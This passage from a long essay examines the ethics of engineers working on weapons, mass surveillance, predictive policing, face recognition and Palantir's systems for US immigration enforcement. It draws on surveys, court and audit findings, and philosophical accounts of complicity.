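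Forge also replies to the usual defences. Missile defence is not purely protective, because a state that strikes first can use it to stop the victim's retaliation. According to Forge, the Soviet Union saw Ronald Reagan's 1983 "Star Wars" plan this way. Precision is equally useful to an attacker who wants to spare a hospital and one who wants to hit it. Weapons that serve as deterrents can later be used to attack. After the Cold War, the United States rearmed cruise missiles that had deterred the Warsaw Pact and used them in the Gulf Wars.

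These replies show that any weapon can serve an aggressor, but not that all weapons serve aggressors equally well. Short-range interceptors around Kyiv are of little use for conquest, while long-range bombers are very useful for it. The 2007 exception also comes too late for the cases that make it attractive. Szilard's efforts began in 1935, four years before the war and ten before the first bomb. Ukraine's drone makers are closer to what Forge had in mind because they were designing under attack, but they started from parts and code that others had developed in peacetime, including ArduPilot.

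The deeper disagreement is about uncertainty. A designer can foresee neither all the harm her weapon will do nor what her refusal will allow. An engineer who turned down work on air defences in 2010 did not know that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Forge therefore needs the further premise that providing the means to harm requires a justification in a way that standing aside does not. Many people believe something like this, but those who judge choices only by their results do not. They treat an unknown future use as one more result to estimate.

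Forge's licensing scheme is more realistic for software than for rifles. A targeting program needs new data, repairs and computers to run on, so its makers may be able to withdraw support when the war or the client changes. But contracts can remove that power, as the reported terms of Project Nimbus do. Anthropic also could not switch off a model once the military had installed it.

### From logistics to autonomous force

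Military tasks differ in how directly they contribute to killing and in how much a machine decides. Jungherr and colleagues built their survey on these two dimensions, which are also useful for sorting jobs.

Software that orders spare parts or schedules lorries kills nobody by itself. The rules of conduct in war hardly apply to it, but whether the war is justified still matters, because an army cannot invade without fuel and ammunition. Engineers have little reason to refuse this work if they trust the client to fight only justified wars, but they have a reason to refuse even this if they think the client is already fighting an unjust one.

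Missile defences are weapons, but they usually target other weapons. The engineer's main worry should be the one Forge raises, that a missile defence may leave its owner freer to attack. How serious this is depends on how much the system can protect. A system that could stop most of a nuclear retaliation might tempt its owner to strike first, whereas a battery protecting a power station from drones would make very little difference.

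Satellite image analysis produces information, and the same information about supply routes can help an aid convoy get through or help a pilot bomb the supplies. An engineer's mistakes can kill people, for instance if the system labels a grain store as an arms depot. Several people usually handle the information before a bomb is dropped, and any of them may catch the error. An engineer considering this work has reason to find out whether they have the time and evidence to do so.

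When software proposes what or whom to attack, part of the duty to spare civilians has to be carried out in the code. Somebody has to decide which signs mark a person as a fighter and how certain the system must be before it adds a target to the list. Suppose it proposes 1,000 targets and 95 per cent of them are legitimate. The other 50 are people or buildings that nobody may attack, and only the human reviewers can save them. Research that Jungherr and colleagues summarise suggests that people who supervise automated systems can lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. Human control is meaningful only if the reviewer understands what the system is doing, can stop it and answers for the result. A reviewer with twenty seconds per target can do little except approve. An engineer can design the screen to show the evidence and the doubts as well as a score, but commanders decide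 how long reviewers have to look at it.

The most autonomous weapons attack without anyone approving the target. Autonomy matters less when the effect is not lethal, as with a drone that jams enemy radios, but these weapons can kill a person without anyone having judged the particular case. Some critics object that the software is not reliable enough, a problem that better systems might in time overcome. Others think no machine should decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful death. Defenders reply that frightened or vengeful soldiers kill the wrong people too, and that no human can act fast enough to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. The need for speed is a good reason to let a ship's guns fire on their own at missiles over open sea, but a much weaker reason to let a drone hunt people in a town. An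 engineer whose only objection is reliability should be able to say what error rate she would accept and who would measure it.

### What the public thinks

Jungherr and colleagues asked the public about six uses of this kind. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country they rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. They gave the lowest rating to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but even this fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it averaged 3.89. (Jungherr and colleagues elsewhere give the midpoint as 3.5, which is not the middle of a scale from 1 to 7.)

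The best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that belief was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions barely predicted overall support, but it was associated with lower ratings for the fully autonomous system.

The public looks warier in an American poll that Morning Consult conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults online on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, with a margin of error of two percentage points. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 per cent thought a human should always make the final decision before any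 use of lethal force. Only 21 per cent wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent preferred research without deployment and 13 per cent opposed even research. Fifty-three per cent preferred to let AI companies restrict military uses, while 29 per cent preferred to require the companies to give the armed forces full access.

Differences in question wording probably explain part of the contrast. Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system" fighting enemy units on a battlefield and asked how appropriate it was. Morning Consult asked about a national policy on AI-controlled weapons. Many people also had not thought much about the subject, and 56 per cent of the American respondents had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute.

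Neither survey can establish whether the work is permissible for an engineer. The nine countries did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and neither survey specifically sampled the people most likely to be bombed. Favourable views of AI in general are not evidence that a targeting system can distinguish fighters from civilians, and majorities have supported unjust wars. Public opinion matters more when the question is whether citizens have consented to what their government does to them, as it often is with surveillance. In the Morning Consult poll, 54 per cent called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and 30 per cent thought it necessary.

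### Targeted and bulk collection

Intelligence agencies use targeted collection on a person or group they have reason to suspect, and in many countries they need a warrant for it. In bulk collection, they gather the communications of huge numbers of people, nearly all of them suspected of nothing, and search the data later.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing that the NSA and its British partner GCHQ were collecting communications data in bulk. The news affected mathematicians in particular because making and breaking codes is mathematical work. The NSA's director told the Senate that October that the agency employed 1,013 mathematicians, and many university mathematicians had worked for one of the two agencies during summers or sabbaticals.

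Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago called on the American Mathematical Society to cut its ties with the NSA. He wanted work for the agency to become "socially unacceptable", as work for the KGB had been for many people in the Soviet Union of his youth. Tom Leinster, who taught mathematics at Edinburgh, took up the question in Britain in *Severing Ties with the NSA* (2013). A few months later, in *Should mathematicians cooperate with GCHQ?* (2014), he listed ways to withdraw. Individuals could stop working for GCHQ, heads of department could refuse staff leave to go there, and the London Mathematical Society could turn down its money.

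Two mathematicians associated with GCHQ replied. Leinster's second article quotes Richard Pinch, GCHQ's adviser on mathematics research, who wrote that the agency's activities were "at all times legal, authorised, necessary and proportionate". Malcolm MacCallum cited 34 terrorist plots that he said the intelligence agencies had thwarted. In a third article, Leinster answered that everyone wants spies to watch suspected terrorists, and that he objected to monitoring everybody else. The figure of 34 came from the head of MI5, who credited the agencies and the police together and did not mention mass surveillance. He also said that almost all the plots came from a known pool of several thousand people, which suggests that targeted surveillance might have been enough. In the United States, the NSA's director conceded to a Senate committee that bulk collection had stopped at most one or two plots,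 after officials had repeatedly claimed 54.

*Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations* (Harris, 2014) introduced two essays by mathematicians who knew the field. Keith Devlin of Stanford had worked from 2002 to 2006 on a Pentagon project to extract useful intelligence from massive amounts of data. He concluded that searches should be "narrow and deep, not wide and shallow", because collecting more data on innocent people makes the few signals that matter harder to find.

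Even an accurate surveillance program can flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose a country of 60 million people contains 3,000 plotters, and a program that scans everyone's messages correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of innocent people. It will flag 2,970 plotters and about 600,000 innocent people, so only about one in 200 of the people flagged will be a plotter.

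Supporters of bulk collection can reply that it also lets analysts start with a known suspect and look back through old records for that person's contacts. This is possible only if somebody kept the records before the suspicion arose. Agencies also watch hostile states and their spies, so foiled terrorist plots are an incomplete measure of what they achieve. These arguments are reasonable, but an agency that says bulk collection is necessary has to show that narrower methods would have failed, and in 2014 neither agency had done this in public.

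Many mathematicians were more disturbed by an apparent attack on encryption. Bohannon (2015), in *Breach of Trust*, recounts how in 2006 the US standards institute NIST approved a flawed method for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. In simplified form, the method uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. The computer multiplies Q by a secret number to produce its output, and multiplies P by the same number to get its next internal state. Anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can multiply an output by d, recover the next state and predict all later outputs. Microsoft researchers spotted the possible flaw in 2007. Documents from Snowden later showed that the NSA alone had written the algorithm and had quietly worked to get it adopted. NIST dropped it in April 2014.

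Part of the NSA's job is to break foreign codes, and it can aim that work at a particular enemy. But a weakness in a public standard exposes everyone who relies on it, including banks and hospitals, to whoever holds or steals the key. Richard George, who had worked for the NSA for 41 years, dismissed the accusation that the agency had created such a weakness as "just innuendo" and wrote that his colleagues "would not dream of violating U.S. citizens' rights". Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, also defended the agency in the American Mathematical Society's journal, but *More on the AMS and NSA* (2015) notes that he never denied that it had created a back door.

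### Consent to secret work

Citizens can consent to spying without knowing who is being watched, but they need to know what kinds of collection the law allows and that someone independent oversees it. Leinster argued that citizens lacked even this knowledge, because senior politicians on national security committees in both countries complained that nobody had told them the programmes existed. Pinch described Britain's oversight as among the most rigorous in the world. But a GCHQ lawyer had called it "a light oversight regime compared with the US", and in May 2014 a committee of MPs judged it "not fit for purpose".

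The United States and Britain have both changed their surveillance laws since 2014. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and a British act of 2016 openly authorised bulk collection but required judicial commissioners to approve the warrants. An engineer deciding today would need to check conclusions from 2014 against the current rules before adopting them.

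Secrecy also distorted the debate. Harris and his co-editor tried hard to find authors who would defend the NSA, and thought the law might have prevented some of those who declined from speaking freely. The shortage of defenders is therefore poor evidence that the agency had no good defence. Insiders who know of a success often cannot publish it, and outsiders must rely on what insiders tell them. Even insiders may not see enough to judge. MacCallum said that GCHQ's mathematicians would be amused to hear that they had little idea how their work would be used, but conceded that the agency shares information internally only with those who need to know. In Slate (2013), a mathematician who had once worked briefly for the NSA wrote that he was horrified by the revelations and sorry to have helped.

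Several mathematicians who thought the NSA had gone too far still opposed a boycott. Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota, who wrote the other essay that Harris introduced, called the deliberate weakening of security standards inexcusable. But he thought the agency did important work against hostile actors and did not discourage his students from applying there. Mike Shulman, commenting on Leinster's first article, argued that NSA mathematicians helped defend free societies and deserved more respect from their colleagues. Devlin refused to collaborate further, but MAA (2014) quotes him as saying that mathematicians should stay away only until the agency follows the Constitution and shows "responsible use of mathematical tools".

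The American Mathematical Society took no action. Its president, David Vogan, had compared weakening encryption to falsifying medical research for profit, but found little support among its other officials. *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA* (2015), a letter of protest, argued that continuing to cooperate with the NSA was as political as withdrawing. Korman and Tong (2016), in *The NSA and the social responsibility of mathematicians*, complained that the profession had largely stayed out of the matter.

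Bohannon did find one mathematician whom the disclosures had unsettled. After the September 2001 attacks, he had felt morally obliged to use his skills to prevent another, and had several times set aside his university research to work for the NSA. For people who shared his motives, he said, "the ethics of the NSA's mission matter a great deal".

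## Judging police and immigration enforcement work

Police forces and immigration agencies act on people who live under the same government as the engineer, whereas armies and foreign intelligence agencies mostly act on people abroad. This gives the public more control over police and immigration work, at least in principle. Voters can remove a sheriff or a mayor, reporters can interview people whom officers stopped, and a judge can free someone whom the police arrested by mistake. This applies less to immigration enforcement, because most of the people it deports cannot vote.

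Police also make a very large number of decisions. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports that Los Angeles police officers deal with the public about 1.5 million times a year and make an arrest in about 24,000 of those encounters. Software that influenced one encounter in a hundred would influence 15,000 a year in that city alone. Each mistake affects an individual, who may lose a job over it.

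Courts can correct such mistakes in principle, but a stop that ends without an arrest rarely reaches a judge. Immigration courts offer less protection than criminal courts. Their judges work for the Justice Department, the government does not have to provide a lawyer, and the law lets officers deport some people without any hearing. An engineer judging this work therefore needs to know how often the software makes mistakes and whether the people affected could find out in time to object.

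### Predicting where crime will happen

The best-known program for predicting crime by place was PredPol, whose maker later renamed itself Geolitica. It divided a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and gave officers a list of the riskiest boxes for each shift, to patrol when they were not answering calls. The method came from earthquake research. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its own box, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect fades with time. The predicted rate of crime in a box at time t is

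λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the box's long-run rate and each tᵢ is the time of a past crime there. θ sets how much each crime adds to the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that addition fades.

The formula contains nothing about race or individuals. But police records leave out crimes that nobody reported and no officer saw, and officers see more crime where they patrol more.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, East and West, have the same amount of drug dealing, but officers have spent more time in East and have recorded 60 arrests there and 40 in West. The department sends out 100 patrols a month, and each patrol makes one arrest wherever it goes. If a program divides the patrols in proportion to past arrests, East gets 60 patrols and 60 more arrests, West gets 40 of each, and the split stays at 60 to 40 even though the two places are alike. If the program instead sends every patrol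 to the neighbourhood with more recorded arrests, East has 160 after one month and 260 after two, while West still has 40. East's share of recorded arrests has then risen from 60 to 87 per cent, although both neighbourhoods still have the same amount of drug dealing.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a small real difference in crime can cause the same runaway even when the program divides patrols in proportion to predicted crime. If patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to another, the program eventually sends every patrol to the second, although its fair share is about 52 per cent. This result assumes that the program learns only from what patrols find. Adding residents' reports weakens the effect considerably. By the paper's formula, if these reports and officers' discoveries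 count equally, the quieter area ends up with about 46 per cent of patrols, when its fair share is just under 48. Engineers can remove the loop by giving discoveries less weight in areas that officers visit more often.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use appeared fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly poor, non-white areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the areas they already policed most. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then simulated a year in which officers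 found 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them. Over that year, the algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in those places.

The Markup (2021) noted that no police force had acted on these predictions, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum explained that they had chosen drugs because health surveys provide a check on police records. She added that residents also report crime unevenly, so their reports may also be biased. That is true, but people whose cars are stolen usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, while a drug sale normally enters the records only if an officer sees it. The risk of feedback therefore depends heavily on which crimes the engineer includes in the model's data.

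Evidence from actual patrols is mixed. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol, analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day a random draw decided whether officers received 20 boxes chosen by the algorithm or 20 chosen by a human analyst, and officers did not know which. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's boxes, but more crime happened there, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. This suggests that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves.

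Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found a less reassuring result in an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019 its police switched to a new set of PredPol boxes, the areas the software flags for patrol, but the software kept calculating the old set in the background. Jabri could then compare boxes officers were told to patrol with similar boxes they were never shown. Patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, but they also widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, the disparity grew because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, it more likely grew because arrests of Black people rose.

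### Whether predictive patrols reduce crime

The most favourable trial took place in Pittsburgh. For a year from November 2017, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, chose 36 hot spots each week, together covering half a per cent of the city. They divided every police zone in two and alternated the extra patrols between the halves. Hot spots with extra patrols had 25.3 per cent fewer serious violent crimes than those without, a difference of 24 crimes. The number of African-American and other non-white victims fell by 39.7 per cent. The researchers found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring streets or that officers were making excessive arrests.

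Only foot patrols made a measurable difference, and Pittsburgh's policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid cracking down on minor offences. Fitzpatrick and colleagues warn that aggressive patrols could do substantial harm. Before the trial, they compared ten forecasting methods. A simple average of the previous twelve months' crimes was the most accurate for places with persistent violence, while a neural network was best at finding temporary flare-ups. Targeting flare-ups spread patrols more widely across the city but prevented fewer crimes than targeting the persistently violent places.

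Results were less encouraging in Philadelphia, where researchers in 2015 and 2016 randomly assigned 20 police districts to usual policing or to one of three ways of using forecasts. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (Pa.) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a review by the US Justice Department, reports that property crime fell by 46 per cent where a marked car did nothing but patrol the predicted boxes. The researchers put the fall at 31 per cent. Unmarked cars had no significant effect, and telling officers about the boxes at roll call had none on property crime. Violent crime rose by 24 per cent with marked cars and 56 per cent with roll-call briefings, but the boxes contained so few violent crimes that these percentages mean little. CrimeSolutions rates this programme "Ineffective" but patrolling hot spots in general "Effective". CEBCP's *Micro Places* lists an earlier trial in Shreveport,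 Louisiana, as showing no evidence of an effect.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime of the right type. But crime in any one small area during any one shift is rare, so even a good forecast will usually miss. A more informative test would compare the software with an experienced sergeant making the same number of predictions.

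Together, the trials support sending officers to high-crime places more clearly than they support buying software to find those places. An engineer who wants to reduce violence should ask what the officers will do when they get there.

### Predicting who will be involved

Chicago's police tried to forecast risk for people instead of places. The first version of their Strategic Subject List, in 2013, used arrest records to estimate a person's risk of being murdered. The score rose if someone arrested with that person was later killed, or if the victim had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed the 426 people on the list for a year and compared them with similar people who were not on it.

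The people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than those in the comparison group. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that figure is based on only nine arrests, against five in the comparison group. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. Headquarters gave district commanders almost no guidance about what to do with the names, so most told their officers to contact the people listed more often. The police told Saunders and colleagues that detectives also searched the list for suspects after a shooting, although engineers had designed the software to find likely victims.

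Later versions scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. This included people arrested for speeding but excluded anyone who had been shot but never arrested. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the scores went almost two and a half years without an update. The scores also counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. A person the police visited because of a score could face harsher charges after a later arrest. About 16 per cent of those with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander said that around 95 per cent were members or associates. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

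Chicago's police records could support a better model, so the failure there was not mainly mathematical. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) built one from records on almost 644,000 people. Almost 17 per cent of the 500 people it ranked at highest risk were shot within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. On average, the model did not overestimate the risk to Black men. But more than four in five of the 500 were not shot, and Heller and colleagues see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using such predictions for law enforcement. They propose offering social services instead, and calculate that a programme that halved the risk would be worth up to $190,900 a person.

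There is also evidence for combining help with a warning, as in "focused deterrence", where police and community workers meet the people at highest risk, warn them about the consequences of violence and offer them support. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence. Wrongly flagging someone as high-risk does far more harm if it leads to an arrest than if it leads to a job offer, so the engineer who sets the threshold for a high score needs to know which will follow.

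### Face recognition

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison. A detective with an image from a shop's security camera may search millions of photographs and receive a ranked list of similar faces. If two strangers match by chance once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten strangers, whether or not the culprit's photograph is in the collection.

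A witness may then pick one of these strangers out of a line-up, because the software returns people who look like the culprit. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over stolen watches after a search matched security footage to his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about thirty hours. Three years later the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Prosecutors dropped both cases. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number may be higher, because police do not always tell defendants that they used the software.

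In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many of them falsely matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although the differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms. Better software would therefore help, but it would not stop a detective from treating a lead as proof. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on the result of a face recognition search, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one.

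Face recognition also helps police find people they have good reason to look for. London's Metropolitan Police scan passers-by for faces on a watchlist, and reported 962 resulting arrests in the year to September 2025. They counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces, eight of them for Black people. In the United States, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that police use of face recognition was associated with lower homicide rates, and found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had linked the technology to wider racial disparities in arrests overall. Cities choose whether and when to adopt it, so neither study can fully separate its effects from those of other changes in policing.

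### Refusals in 2020 and 2022

In June 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, American mathematicians published a letter calling on their colleagues to stop working with police departments. More than 1,400 researchers signed it within weeks. The mathematicians singled out predictive policing and argued that mathematics could make racist practices look scientific. They also called for public audits of algorithms that could greatly affect people's lives.

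Chicago offers some support for the argument about appearances, since officers there trusted a score they did not understand. But if researchers had refused all such work, as in the boycott, less would be known about when these programs fail, because the Pittsburgh trial and the first evaluation of Chicago's list both needed the cooperation of the police. A supporter of the boycott could answer that inspectors and journalists can investigate without becoming partners of the police, as they did in Chicago and Plainfield.

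Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, but governments are still pursuing predictive policing. Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype* describes a plan for an interactive crime map that would cover England and Wales by 2030. The map would combine police records with data from councils and social services.

Three large companies also withdrew from police face recognition in June 2020. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition, Amazon barred police from using its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until a national law regulated the technology. Amazon later extended its ban indefinitely, and in 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. But in 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included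 face matching, and in 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's image software. Police also continued to use face recognition from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, which had never withdrawn.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

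Smith's defenders could point out that armed officers in Uvalde had waited outside the classroom for more than an hour while children were dying. The members who resigned objected that the plan required constant surveillance of schoolchildren and that the company had gone ahead publicly without them. They had also advised Axon on face recognition, and that issue remained unsettled after they left. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

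### What Palantir's systems do for ICE

Palantir's early work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was mainly for the investigative branch, which pursues crimes such as smuggling and trafficking, rather than the branch that carries out deportations. The company's FALCON software let investigators search records and map connections between people. In 2014 Palantir won a contract worth about $41 million for a system called Investigative Case Management. According to a 2016 Department of Homeland Security privacy assessment, agents use the system to open case files, link people and evidence to them, and search other government databases from the same screen.

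The two branches were never clearly separate. Documents published by The Intercept in 2019 show that ICE used the case system during a 2017 operation against relatives who had taken in children who crossed the border alone. Agents arrested 443 people in the operation.

In April 2025 ICE added about $30 million to the case management contract for a new system, ImmigrationOS. The procurement documents list three functions: helping ICE decide whom to arrest first, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and following each case from identification to removal. The priorities for arrest include violent criminals, alleged gang members and people who have overstayed a visa. In the documents, "near real-time visibility" refers to people who are leaving voluntarily, though NPR reported that the system would give ICE this visibility into migrants' movements. *Palantir and the rule of law*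 (Piper, 2025) reports that ICE chose Palantir partly because a new system would be easier to connect to the Palantir software the agency already used.

In January 2026, 404 Media described a Palantir tool called ELITE, based on a copy of its user guide. ELITE maps potential deportation targets, opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems lists another Palantir tool, which summarises tips from the public.

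### The dispute over ICE

Defenders of this work first point out that Congress decides who may stay in the United States, and that presidents of both parties have deported millions of people under its laws. In Pirate Wires (2025), a former Palantir employee argues that the company's critics cannot name a law it has broken, and that they dislike the existing immigration laws but attack a contractor instead of persuading voters to change them. This is a good answer to the charge that Palantir itself breaks the law, but a weaker one to the charge that ICE breaks the law with Palantir's help, because a supplier can obey every law while its customer does not.

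Better records could also protect people. The Government Accountability Office found that between 2015 and early 2020 ICE arrested 674 people who were potentially US citizens and deported 70 of them. A system that showed an officer someone's naturalisation record or pending asylum claim before an arrest might prevent some of these errors. A government that cannot find its own files may enforce the law crudely, by raiding workplaces and questioning everyone there. The former employee in Pirate Wires calls Palantir's work part of "a much-needed tech upgrade in government".

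Critics reply that efficiency is the danger, because making each arrest cheaper and faster lets the agency make more of them. The number of mistakes can then grow even if the error rate falls, as with more precise air strikes. Faster arrests also strain the slower parts of the process. Officers can find an address in a database in seconds, but a person facing deportation needs weeks to find a lawyer and gather evidence. Thirteen former Palantir employees were among those who publicly condemned the company's work for the administration.

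Critics worry most about the use of data collected for other purposes. In MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era*, Michael McGrath, who used to run a competitor, said that Palantir's platforms can combine tax, employment and family records with a person's immigration status. He called this a potential "big asset" and a "big risk". In 2025 the tax authority agreed to give ICE the addresses of some taxpayers, and the health department gave it access to records on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Federal judges later restricted both arrangements. Immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns partly because the government had long promised to keep the returns confidential. If they stop filing, or keep a sick child away from a clinic, data sharing harms people whom ICE never arrests.

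The investor Paul Graham asked Palantir to commit publicly not to build anything that would help the government violate the Constitution. Ted Mabrey, a Palantir executive, answered that the company had "made this promise so many ways from Sunday". Graham was not satisfied. Such a general promise is hard to test without knowing who at Palantir would notice a violation and what they could switch off.

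Some of the disagreement is about facts that ICE or Palantir could publish. If the defenders are right, citizens and legal residents should make up a smaller share of arrests once officers start using the software. Arrests of named people should replace sweeps, and most of those arrested should fit the stated priorities. If the critics are right, arrests should rise faster than errors fall, and officers should use maps like ELITE's to choose whole neighbourhoods to raid. ProPublica found that immigration agents had held more than 170 US citizens in roughly the first nine months of Trump's second term. Many were held during raids and protests rather than in a search for a named person. Better data could reduce that number only if ICE used it to make fewer indiscriminate arrests.

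Access logs would show whether officers looked up people they had no reason to investigate. Comparing ELITE's address scores with what officers found at the door would show how often the software sent them to the wrong home. Engineers on the project may be able to see such records, while outsiders would probably need a lawsuit or an inspector general to get them. An engineer could not learn from these records whether the immigration laws are just, and someone who thinks it wrong to deport a settled family would still object if every address were correct.

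## The case for refusing

An engineer may believe that a client will do wrong with her work and still not see why that should be her fault. Somebody else orders the air strike or the arrest and has to answer for it. Anyone who calls her complicit needs to explain why she shares the blame.

### Sharing the aim and supplying the help

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant who knowingly helps his master rape a woman commits no mortal sin if he acts from fear that his master will mistreat him or throw him out of the house. The servant might hate what his master is doing, but he lends his shoulders or carries a ladder so that his master can climb through the woman's window.

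In the eighteenth century the theologian Alphonsus Liguori distinguished formal from material cooperation in wrongdoing, and Catholic writers still use the distinction. Formal cooperation contributes to the wrongdoer's bad will and is always wrong. Material cooperation contributes only to the bad action, without the helper intending the wrong. It can be permissible if the helper has a good enough reason, given how grave the wrong is and how closely the help bears on it. Some later writers simplified the distinction by counting cooperation as formal only when the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention. By that definition almost no engineer would be cooperating formally, since few of them want an air force to kill civilians.

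Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, argues that Liguori was stricter. Liguori thought that a servant cooperated formally just by carrying his master's love letters to a mistress, even out of grave fear. Flannery's example is an abortion, which he regards as a serious wrong. A medical student who opposes it but hands over the instruments is doing something that makes sense only as part of the operation, unlike a receptionist who keeps people out of the room during every kind of procedure. By the same reasoning, an engineer who tunes a program to find peaceful protesters for arrest resembles the student, and one who keeps the police department's email running resembles the receptionist. Even the receptionist needs a good reason to stay, such as having a family to support and no other job within reach, which a software engineer with several job offers could hardly claim.

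Liguori's examples do not fit together well, as Flannery admits. Liguori called holding a ladder for a thief morally indifferent in itself, and it is hard to see why carrying a letter is any different. His labels will not settle a difficult case for an engineer. She will find it more useful to consider the pope's point that disliking the client's aim does not excuse the person who helps.

### Acting as part of a group

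In a large organisation, one person's help may be too small to change anything. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind.

Kutz answers with his Complicity Principle: "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate" in the wrong, whether or not I make a difference to it. He compares collective action to a picnic where one friend buys the wine and another the cheese. Both can say "we had a picnic" because each acted for the sake of the shared outing, and each crew can say "we burned the city" in the same sense.

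*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) discusses two of Kutz's cases that are close to engineering. A man designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She protests that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

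Pauer-Studer objects that this reply relies too much on psychology. Some people are very good at keeping the parts of their lives separate, and Miriam may feel no tension. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether Miriam's account of her job is coherent, given the rules and purposes of the institution behind it. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, who could not coherently claim a blameless professional role inside that organisation. Her test works best where the institution's basic purposes are criminal. If an army or police force forbids the abuses its members commit, an engineer can still coherently say she serves its lawful purpose.

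Other critics find it odd to hold people accountable for something they did not affect. Peter Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, answers by imagining an airman who says he does not care about the bombing of Dresden because his own plane had no effect on the number of dead. Most people would think something was morally wrong with him. But that reaction shows only that he ought to feel regret, which is weaker than blame.

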